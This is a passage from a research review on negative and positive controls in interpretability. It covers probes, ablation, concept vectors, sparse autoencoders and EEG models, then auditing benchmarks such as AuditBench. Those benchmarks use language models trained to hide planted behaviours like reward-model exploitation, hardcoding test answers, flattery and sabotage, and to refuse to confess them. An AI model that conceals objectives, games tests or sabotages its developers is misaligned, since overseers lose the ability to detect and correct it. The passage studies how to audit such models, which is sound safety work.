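Even a well-chosen control task cannot show whether a network uses the property being probed. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property. A probe for a hospital tag could be accurate and selective on a clean network that detects the tag but does not use it in its predictions.

### Properties that cannot help the model

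In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether probes find properties that are useless for a model's task. The task, as in the UNMASK study, was to judge how one sentence relates to another. The properties were the tense of the main verb and whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

For tense, the researchers kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 of 392,702 training examples. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it couldn't help a network tell the labels apart. The researchers trained one network on these pairs and another on a random sample of the same size from the full data, then probed both for tense. They did the same for the other two properties. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the network trained on the random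 sample, and the second is for the network trained on data in which the property never varied.

| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4%, 82.2% | 76.6%, 75.7% | 75.5%, 74.4% |
| LSTM, average of its states | 82.9%, 82.8% | 79.5%, 78.8% | 76.1%, 75.5% |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4%, 78.4% | 81.5%, 78.9% | 72.7%, 72.8% |

The study made 12 such comparisons with a fourth type of network. Making the property useless lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 2.6 at most. A tester who treated any accuracy well above 50% as evidence of reliance would have flagged all 12 networks for which the property was useless.

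Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense on the simplest network fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. Networks trained on constant tense and those trained on varied tense still had similar scores.

Ravichander and colleagues never checked whether the networks trained on the random samples used tense, so the experiment has no network known to rely on it. The similar scores could come from two networks that both ignored tense. Training a network only on the past tense also doesn't push it to erase the information about tense that its word vectors already contain. The researchers' automatic tense labels matched those in the standard probing data only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences may have remained in the training data.

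Their second experiment is closer to the design with planted and clean models. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the right answer was "follows" if both strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c in four different ways. In one version, half of all strings received a c at random. In another, both strings received a c whenever the answer was "follows", which made it a perfect shortcut. The other two versions linked the c to strings that began with an a. In all four versions, a probe detected the c much more often than chance, even when it was pure noise. Networks with fewer units stored less of this useless information but did the main task just as well.

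This shows that a probe can find a cue in a network even when the cue was no use to the network. This conclusion holds even though the study doesn't confirm that the network trained with the perfect shortcut relied on the cue.

### Deleting what the probe found

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers often delete the direction that a probe found and run the rest of the model. If h is the activation and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace h with

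h′ = h − (h · w)w.

Ablating the direction w sets the activation's component along w to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. People usually read a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model depended on the property, and no drop as evidence that it didn't.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that this deletion doesn't remove the property. In one network, the original probe had an accuracy of 0.987, and a new probe trained on the activations after the deletion had an accuracy of 0.988. Across 15 combinations of task and architecture, with four training runs each, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of the 60 runs.

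Deleting a probe's direction may not show whether the model could do without the property that the probe reads. Suppose a layer stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction gives (0, y). If the next layer uses the first copy, the model fails even though y is still present in the second. If the next layer uses the second copy, the output does not change even though the model is using y.

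Jiang therefore deletes one direction, trains a new probe, deletes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing or the procedure reaches a limit. Earlier work on amnesic probing had already combined this kind of erasure with a test of the model's behaviour. Jiang adds a check with a new probe in every case and compares the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. Without that comparison, the result would be hard to interpret, because removing a large part of a layer can harm a model whatever the directions contain.

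The networks had four layers with 128 dimensions each. They learned to track whether a string had contained an odd or even number of ones, the order of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations, or the depth of nested brackets. The table gives the share of each network's above-chance accuracy that was lost, averaged over four training runs. A Mamba network updates a running state instead of using attention.

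| Task and network | Directions deleted | Loss, the probes' directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Transformer | 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Odd or even, Mamba | 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Order of objects, Transformer | 96 | 97% | 4% |
| Nested brackets, Transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Nested brackets, Transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |

On the first two tasks, deleting a single direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%, so the usual test would have suggested that they hardly used the property. Deleting the whole set of directions led to the opposite conclusion. When 100 of the 128 directions were deleted (last row), even random deletions did severe damage, so the comparison at 32 directions is more informative.

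The erasure was often incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs deleted the maximum of 100 directions without bringing the probe down to chance. The results also varied a lot between runs. In one Mamba network, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the network's own accuracy did not fall. The network may have used a non-linear trace of the property, which linear probes can't detect.

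These results are also limited as evidence about shortcuts, because in all three tasks Jiang erased the answer that the network was trained to give. The networks had to represent that answer, so the experiments work as positive controls. The study doesn't include the matching negative control, a property that a network encodes but ignores, such as tense in the networks of Ravichander and colleagues. Erasing such a property might still lower accuracy if its directions also carried something useful. Deleting random directions doesn't test for this, because it matches only the number of deletions. A better comparison would erase the hospital tag from a planted network and from a clean network that encodes the tag equally well, and check that only the planted network's predictions change.

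The choice of layer also matters, because a tester who deletes a direction only at the layer where the probe is most accurate could miss most of the effect. In a version of the language model Pythia-160M retrained on nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting a single direction had the largest effect four layers earlier, where it lowered performance by 30 percentage points. In a retrained Mamba model, deleting the direction lowered performance by less than one point at the probe's best layer and by 46 points four layers earlier.

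### Concept vectors that represent something else

A concept vector usually comes from a linear probe, so it has the same weakness. TCAV's success in the early test with captions on photographs is good evidence that concept vectors can work when testers know the cue and can produce clean examples of it. A vector for "horse" learned from ordinary photographs may instead represent grass, fences or riders, which would make a high "horse" score misleading.

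Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be without training on any image of its concept. They used a ResNet50 trained on photographs and 148 kinds of object. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected images that this probe wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to distinguish those images from others that also lacked the object.

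On new images, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the second probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same object was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary concept vectors depend heavily on features that merely accompany the object.

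The accuracy of the second probes shows that a good score is weak evidence about what a vector represents. The similarity of the vectors is less convincing. The first probe was trained on images of horses and then used to select the images for the second, so some information about horses reached the second probe indirectly. Choosing images that score highly along one direction also tends to produce a second vector that points in a similar direction, whatever the images show. Some of the shared features may be part of the concept. If the first probe misclassifies cows as horses, the two vectors may both represent "large animal with four legs", which is a less serious fault than both representing "field".

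Planting a cue largely avoids the problem of a concept vector representing something that only correlates with the concept. To get a vector for a hospital tag, testers can paste the tag onto a random half of a set of radiographs, so that tagged and untagged images don't differ in anything else on average. If they collect naturally tagged images instead, the vector may represent the brightness of that hospital's images or the patients it treats. For natural concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend testing the vector on hard cases, checking whether it responds to the part of the image that contains the object, and checking that it still works after changes to the image.

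### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Analyses with a sparse autoencoder depend on the features it happened to learn, so testers need to know whether a finding requires those features. One test is to replace the learned features with random directions and repeat the analysis. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) adopt this control from Korznikov and colleagues and combine it with a comparison between repeated training runs.

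They studied how further training changes Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. On 500 texts, they recorded which features in one layer were active together with which features in a later layer, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. To compare two models, they took all the pairs that appeared in either list and calculated the share that appeared in only one. After the model was briefly trained on examples of function calls, about 6% of the pairs differed from those of the original model. Two models trained in the same way from different random seeds differed from each other by 3.4% to 3.8%, so the variation between reruns was more than half as large as the apparent effect of training. The 2022 study of heatmaps by Adebayo and colleagues lacked this comparison between clean networks.

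The remaining effect was clear and also appeared in a second language model. It still stood out from the variation between runs of another training method when random directions replaced the learned features. The training therefore changed the activations, but this finding isn't evidence that the learned features are meaningful, because random directions revealed the effect too.

In the original model, before reinforcement learning, 1% of the active features in the later layer already received 42.7% of the total weight of the connections. Someone who examined only a model trained by reinforcement learning might have wrongly attributed this concentration to that training.

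As in the test against random networks, the number of reruns limits how small the p-value can be. With four reruns, it can't be below one in five, however large the effect. Autoencoders also vary, and the study cites earlier work in which those trained on identical data shared only about 30% of their features. If a single autoencoder has no feature for a hospital tag, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode the tag.

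### Null, positive and consequence rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) separates the descriptive test used to accept a finding from the consequence test, which checks what the finding implies. For example, the descriptive test might check whether a feature tends to fire before a certain word, and the consequence test might delete the feature and check whether the model gets worse at predicting that word. The paper defines three rates.

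| Rate | Candidates | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Null acceptance rate | Candidates built to contain nothing of interest | The share that the descriptive test accepts |
| Positive acceptance rate | Candidates known to be genuine | The share that the descriptive test accepts |
| Consequence agreement rate | Accepted candidates that are not nulls | The share that the consequence test supports |

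The first two are the false-alarm rate and the detection rate of the descriptive test. The third is closer to the share of flags that are correct, but it doesn't match that share exactly because the consequence test can also make mistakes.

A descriptive test can have a high null acceptance rate because it does not test the claim. The researchers fitted maps from the activations of one language model to those of another. Their descriptive test accepted a map if it predicted the second model's activations well or if a standard similarity score (linear CKA) was high. The similarity score depends only on the two sets of activations, so scrambling the map does not change it. This test accepted 12 of 20 null maps. A consequence test, which changed the first model's activations and checked whether the map carried the effect over to the second, rejected all 20 and accepted all four genuine maps.

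The experiment with sparse autoencoders had the opposite problem. The researchers trained one autoencoder on each of two layers in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each feature, they measured a word's enrichment by dividing how often the word comes next when the feature is active by how often it appears in the text as a whole. A word that makes up 1% of the text but 20% of the words that follow the feature has an enrichment of 20. A feature passed the descriptive test if its highest enrichment was above 4.

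Each autoencoder had four nulls: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates shuffled, a real feature with added noise, and a feature that almost never fired. The test rejected all 16. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no null had an enrichment above 1.2, while the features used to make the noisy copies had values from 137 to 187. The paper acknowledges that this set of nulls "tests little". Even if the 16 were independent, the result would be compatible with a null acceptance rate of up to 17%. The paper gives no positive acceptance rate for enrichment, so it doesn't show how many genuine features the test would miss.

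For the consequence test, the researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each autoencoder. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the model's activations and measured how much the prediction error rose where the feature's word came next (ΔL₁) and elsewhere (ΔL₂). They counted the feature as supported if ΔL₁ was positive and

(ΔL₁ − ΔL₂) / (standard error of the difference) > 1.96.

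They compared each feature with three others that fired about as often and as strongly but were associated with different words. Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and a suitable match.

| Autoencoder | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% |
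| All | 45% | 0.5% |

Enrichment therefore carries information about what a feature does, but more than half of the accepted features failed the consequence test. The 0.5% for the controls is low partly because most of a feature's three controls had to pass. With only one control per feature, the figure is 2%, about what a threshold of 1.96 would produce by chance. The 45% pass rate for accepted features falls to 31% if features whose words were too rare to test are counted as failures.

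A feature could fail the consequence test because it doesn't have the expected effect or because the test missed it. To find out how often the test misses real effects, the researchers used a positive control. For each word, they calculated the direction in activation space that most increases the model's score for that word, deleted it and ran the same test. The deletion should harm the prediction of that word more than other predictions.

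On Pythia-160M, the control always worked as intended, and the test detected 90% of these directions. On Pythia-410M, the control often failed. At layer 8, deleting the direction harmed other predictions more in 93% of cases, and the test detected only 7% of the directions. But 42% of the ordinary features at that layer passed the test, so the 7% reflects the failed control more than a weakness in the test. The paper therefore uses the positive control only for Pythia-160M, where 40% of the enriched features and none of the matched controls had support.

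If the test detects 90% of real effects, a result of 40% implies a true share of about 44%, so missed effects would account for only about 4 percentage points. The true share could be considerably higher, though, because the researchers chose the control directions for their strong influence on the word, and the test would more easily miss features with weaker effects. The 90% is also somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same score to select the valid cases and to calculate the detection rate.

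The results differed when the researchers activated each feature where it was normally inactive, instead of deleting it. In this test, 65% of the features helped to predict the expected word. Seventy percent passed this test, the deletion test or both. The activation test had no matched controls, so nobody knows how many unrelated features would also have passed. Still, deletion can miss a feature when another does the same job, as in Jiang's example.

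The researchers fixed their analysis plan before they first compared the features with matched controls. That comparison supported 46% of the features and 7% of the controls. They then changed several parts of the procedure, including how they assigned a word to each feature, and repeated the comparison. The contrast with the controls was large both times, so it probably doesn't depend on those changes, but the exact figures are less reliable than they would be if the plan hadn't changed.

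### A sequence of controls for brain recordings

Each control rules out only some explanations, so testers need several. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, applies several to networks that process electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity taken from the scalp. Developers train these networks on many recordings, and other researchers then fit a probe to the activations to diagnose a disease or detect a seizure. A high score might reflect what the network learned in training, its architecture, or the probe, or it might only look high because the alternatives it was compared with were weak.

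Zare accepts that a network's training gave it an advantage only if the claim passes four conditions in order:

1. The probe beats the best simple features, such as the strength of the signal in each frequency band.
2. The confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.
3. The network's published training data did not include the test data or closely related recordings.
4. The probe beats one on the same network with random weights, and does better with the true labels than with shuffled ones.

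A claim that fails one condition fails overall, even if it passes a later one. The table gives AUCs for three of the claims. REVE and BIOT are two of the five networks in the study.

| Claim | Trained network | Best simple features | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVE detects seizures | 0.793 | 0.739 | 0.691 | 0.502 |
| BIOT distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from good health | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.503 |
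| REVE distinguishes normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia | 0.570 | 0.734 | 0.667 | Not run |

The seizure claim fails the second condition. The comparison with simple features involved only 23 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 11.2 percentage points, which includes zero. REVE may still have an advantage, but these data can't establish one. The preprocessing also put the simple features at a disadvantage by removing the absolute strength of the signal, which could help to detect seizures. As the last two columns show, the seizure result did beat all three networks with random weights and all 100 sets of shuffled labels.

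For Alzheimer's disease, the probe on trained BIOT did far better with the true labels than with shuffled ones, but a probe on BIOT with random weights did almost exactly as well. The recordings contained information about the disease, and there is no sign that BIOT's training made that information easier to extract.

On the third task, which used recordings from a South Korean hospital, all five networks did worse than the simple features, and REVE did better with random weights than with its trained ones. None of the study's six tasks met all four conditions. Zare formulated the conditions after the analyses, so they describe the results and are not predictions that the networks failed to meet.

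In another of the protocol's controls, Zare trained REVE further on recordings from Western countries, with either correct or scrambled labels, then tested it on the South Korean recordings. The average AUC on a two-class version of the task was 0.8397 with correct labels and 0.8392 with scrambled labels. This suggests that the correct labels contributed nothing, but the two conditions also differed in training length and random seeds, which could have hidden a real effect.

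Zare also trained probes to identify which of two datasets a recording came from. For all five networks the AUC was 1.000, and it fell to about 0.5 when Zare shuffled the dataset labels. For REVE, it stayed above 0.999 after Zare limited both datasets to the same frequencies and put the signals on the same scale. The activations therefore encode a recording's source almost perfectly. The datasets differ in equipment, data preparation and patients, and any of these could account for the result. Differences between the datasets can't explain the diagnostic scores in the table, because Zare trained and tested each diagnostic probe within a single dataset. A diagnostic probe trained on both datasets together could use the source as a shortcut, as the pneumonia networks did.

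## Language models with planted hidden behaviours

Researchers who study language models often plant a behaviour instead of an input cue. They train a model to do something odd or undesirable, such as flattering every user, then ask investigators who haven't been told the behaviour to identify it. The trained model, often called a model organism, is a positive control. Investigators describe the behaviour in words, so someone has to judge whether the description is close enough to what was planted.

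Much of this work follows an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit systematic errors in reward models, which are networks that imitate human ratings and guide a language model's training. The model also learned to conceal this behaviour. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) notes that people can't replay such a game once they know the answer. Later tests therefore use AI agents, which can start each run with no memory of earlier ones.

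### AuditBench

In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models with planted behaviours. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with freely available weights, and made four versions of the model for each behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattery or growing more peppy as the chat goes on, appear in most conversations. Others need a particular context. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

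The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained the model either on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that had revealed the behaviour. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers also trained each model not to confess. They used a weaker and a stronger form of this training, which, combined with the two planting methods, gives the four versions. They confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did.

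The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It chats with the model being tested and uses any extra tool the researchers have given it. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it submits ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model judges the guesses, and the run succeeds if at least one is right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran each set 16 times on every model, so each set's overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

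The black-box tools change only how the investigator prompts the model or samples from it. One of them, text completion, has the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format. In the scaffolded version, a helper model writes up to 100 varied openings and returns all the continuations together. The white-box tools read or change the model's activations. They include sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates the activations of an intermediate layer into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, and the researchers tested two directions.

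| Tools given to the investigator | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only (the default) | 35.5% |
| Chat and one plain black-box sampling tool | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling, which supplies the start of a reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
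| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The gain from scaffolded text completion came mostly from the models trained on documents. The tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with weaker training against confession and 82.6% on those with stronger training. The overall rate of 58.0% therefore implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may write another when given a plain-text opening, so part of the tool's success probably comes from how the researchers planted the behaviour.

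White-box tools helped only on the models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. The success rate on these models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% across the five white-box tools. On the models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training, it stayed at about 34%. After the stronger training against confession, the white-box tools did worse than chat alone, by an average of 3.5 percentage points on the models trained on documents and 3.8 on those trained on conversations.

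The rise from 40.2% to 46.9% is based on only 14 models, so one model can noticeably shift the average. One of the 14 expresses scepticism about laws to regulate AI. This behaviour was identified in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. For activation oracles, this model adds 5.8 points to the group's average.

It was also among the 12 models on which the researchers had tuned their tools. All 12 had the weaker training against confession, so tuning may have contributed to the better results on models with that training. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because half of the 12 had learned from conversations, and the white-box tools brought no clear gain on models trained that way.

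### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool can produce good evidence and still not help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They also tested each tool without an agent. In one version, a language model was told the planted behaviour and judged whether each piece of the tool's output pointed towards it. The judge's task is much easier than the agent's, because the judge only has to recognise evidence for an answer it was given.

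Agents often didn't use a tool that would have helped. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed some behaviours in the models trained on documents, but the agent with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. The scaffolding helped by generating many different openings for the agent.

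Other tools misled agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. Agents with Petri identified the model that defers to mistaken users more often than agents with chat alone (41 of 64 runs compared with 17), but identified the model that protects animals less often (37 of 64 compared with 60). Steering models towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

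Agents may miss the right hypothesis even when they have relevant evidence. One model hardcodes the answers to the test cases when given impossible programming problems. Sparse autoencoders revealed features in it for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for hardcoding. Some of these failures may come from using a small investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may depend less on scaffolding.

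### What the agent would report about a clean model

AuditBench measures how often an investigator finds a planted behaviour, but Sheshadri and colleagues report no runs on a model with nothing planted, where every guess would be wrong. Their scoring also ignores false alarms, so a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a complete success. If the ten guesses in each run describe different behaviours, a success rate of 58.0% means that only 5.8% of guesses are right.

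An agent could also guess some planted behaviours without any evidence. Flattery is a common complaint about chatbots, so an agent might list it for any model. If a fixed list of ten common complaints matched 3 of the 14 planted behaviours, it would score 21% on the benchmark. For comparison, the average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession.

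Testers could measure such accidental matches with little extra work by comparing the guesses about one model with the behaviours planted in the others. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, run this kind of check on smaller models by applying the judge for one planted behaviour to models with a different one. They found a very low rate of accidental matches for activation oracles. The same check on AuditBench would show how much of the 35.5% comes from guesses that fit almost any chatbot.

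It wouldn't show how often an investigator reports a hidden behaviour in a clean model. To measure that, testers would have to run the agent on the original Llama and ask the agent whether that model has a hidden behaviour. A better control would be a Llama trained on ordinary conversations and then given the same training against confession, because extra training can leave side effects that an investigator might notice.

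AuditBench itself had such a side effect. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts and found that in 20.3% of them the suspect model had continued its reply with an invented user message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger training against confession. The researchers traced the problem to faulty training data, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Under the benchmark's scoring, an accurate report of this fault would have counted as wrong.

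In January 2026, Anthropic described a blind audit that included two benign models. It had also trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, though not to hide the attempts. The audit identified all three and flagged neither benign model. With so few models, these results are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

### Whether the planted behaviours are there to find

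If a model doesn't show its planted behaviour, a tool that reports nothing has made no mistake. Kane, Jiao and colleagues checked 13 AuditBench models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). The models were versions of Qwen3-14B that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained on the same data as the larger Llama models behind AuditBench's main results. All 13 had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

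Kane and colleagues registered two criteria in advance. On prompts designed to trigger the behaviour, the planted model had to show it in more than 50% of its responses. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from the original Qwen3-14B also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. For example, a planted model that flatters the user in 80% of its responses would pass the first criterion, but it would fail the second if the original model does so in 65%, because the difference is only 15 points.

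Seven of the 13 met both criteria. They were the models that oppose AI regulation, protect animals, praise Anthropic's researchers, invent citations, encourage emotional attachment, defend the dignity of objects and hardcode test cases. The six that failed had other planted behaviours:

- flattery
- self-promotion
- deference to mistaken users
- loyalty to Russia
- reward functions that an AI could exploit
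- hidden messages about AI welfare in synthetic data

A model that fails the check may still have been affected by its training. The planted loyalty to Russia, for example, is a subtle preference, but the judge had to score any balanced answer with a neutral conclusion as zero. The check is more useful for deciding whether a behaviour is strong enough that a tool should be faulted for missing it. If only 7 of 13 models show their planted behaviour, a perfect tool would score 54% without lucky guesses.

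It is unclear how far this applies to the Llama models. Investigators with chat alone reliably identified flattery and self-promotion in them, although both behaviours failed the check on Qwen. Training may have instilled the behaviours more strongly in Llama, the larger model. But an investigator that suspected every chatbot of flattery would also have succeeded, and only runs on a Llama model without planted behaviours could rule that out.

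Kane and colleagues tested their own auditing tool, limited-parameter fine-tuning, on the seven models that passed. An auditor trains a small share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how strongly the model adopts it. A model that already has the hidden tendency should need less training. The researchers used behaviours related to the ones AuditBench had planted, but not the exact same ones. For the model that opposes AI regulation, for instance, they used answers that dismiss safety checks inside AI companies. All seven models adopted the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when the researchers trained 10% to 20% of the weights.

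The original Qwen3-14B is a weak control for this comparison because it had none of AuditBench's additional training. The study's own planted models have better controls. Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only under certain system prompts, and five controls to always give acceptable answers under the same prompts. Ten attempts to make the models reveal the behaviour, using chosen openings or a change of persona, didn't distinguish the planted models from the controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished them for all five behaviours.

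### Traces of the training method

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones because planting usually means training a model on one narrow topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that such training affects the model even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after the narrow training, and at each of the first five tokens calculated

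δ = average of (h_after − h_before),

where h is the activation of a middle layer. They translated δ into words, and also added it to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. When they asked a model trained on false facts about cake baking for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

The researchers gave this information to an agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the broad subject or aim for 91% of them, using at most five prompts to the original and trained models. An agent without this information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The relative gap was wider for details, where the first agent scored highly on 30% of the models and the second on 1%.

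Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along δ with its value from the original model. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers also found little or no trace after the broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

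High detection rates on narrowly trained models may therefore depend on a trace that natural behaviours don't leave. The trace may also reveal only the topic of the training data. A model trained on correct baking advice would probably show signs of baking too, so it would make a good negative control for the model trained on false baking facts.

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the training method affects detection. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small language models: belief in false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each behaviour, they used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until the models showed it about equally often. In nearly every case, the rate was within six percentage points of a reference model's. If a tool detected a behaviour more easily in one model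 than in another, it was therefore unlikely to be only because the first model showed it more often.

Detection still varied widely. The table gives the average accuracy of an investigator that used activation oracles to identify the behaviour.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over the methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the behaviour built into a stage of general chatbot training | 10.8% |
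| Training on the replies of another planted model | 16.3% |

The method in the second row is probably closest to how a behaviour would arise naturally, and the investigator failed about nine times in ten when the behaviour was planted that way. The ranking of the other methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the language model. Retraining the model with false baking facts on the same data in a different order made little difference, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the spread. The models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones might give different results.

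The two studies got different results from one remedy, adding unrelated text to the training data. Minder and colleagues found that this greatly weakened the trace, even with one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of each. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, the added text substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four.

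Part of the disagreement may come from the strength of the planted behaviour. In the earlier study, added text also weakened the models' belief in the planted facts, especially in one model, and weaker beliefs should be harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues held the strength constant. The tools also differed, since Minder and colleagues didn't use activation oracles. Both studies used the logit lens, and with it the later study also found a moderate tendency for added text to make detection harder.

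Both studies compare a trained model with the original. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally did worse without that comparison, and an auditor may not have a suitable original. For benchmarks, they recommend planting each behaviour in many ways, matching how strongly the models show it, and not treating any single model's result as meaningful by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues also argue for varied training, because nobody knows which method produces models most like those that auditors will face.

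### Behaviours that nobody planted

The main argument for planting behaviours is that natural ones lack a known answer against which to check a tool's explanation. If a tool suggests that a model behaved well because it had recognised a test, there may be no way to check. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) showed in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that some natural behaviours do have an answer that researchers can measure. They look for odd responses to real users' prompts, change one thing in the prompt, and count how often the behaviour still occurs.

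Google's language model Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the wrong range for the function's output. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 responses. The misleading names therefore helped cause the error, although nobody had planted the error.

The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. The false claims are negative controls, and they are plausible because the investigating agent had thought each edit worth trying. Another language model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was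 true. In some conditions, it could consult a tool up to five times.

The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. These are the AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Model making the prediction | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
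| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, and more tool calls didn't help.

The tools did change individual answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73% without it, and wrongly flagged 19% of the edits that didn't, down from 26%. The tool made the model less likely to predict an effect, much as a higher threshold would, but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

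Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with planted behaviours to where the evidence is. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, its activations may represent that word even when the conversation never mentions it, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. In the example with the misleading names, everything relevant is in the prompt, and the investigator needs to know which part caused the error. The tools almost never show this. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link in three of the 479 true claims the researchers examined.

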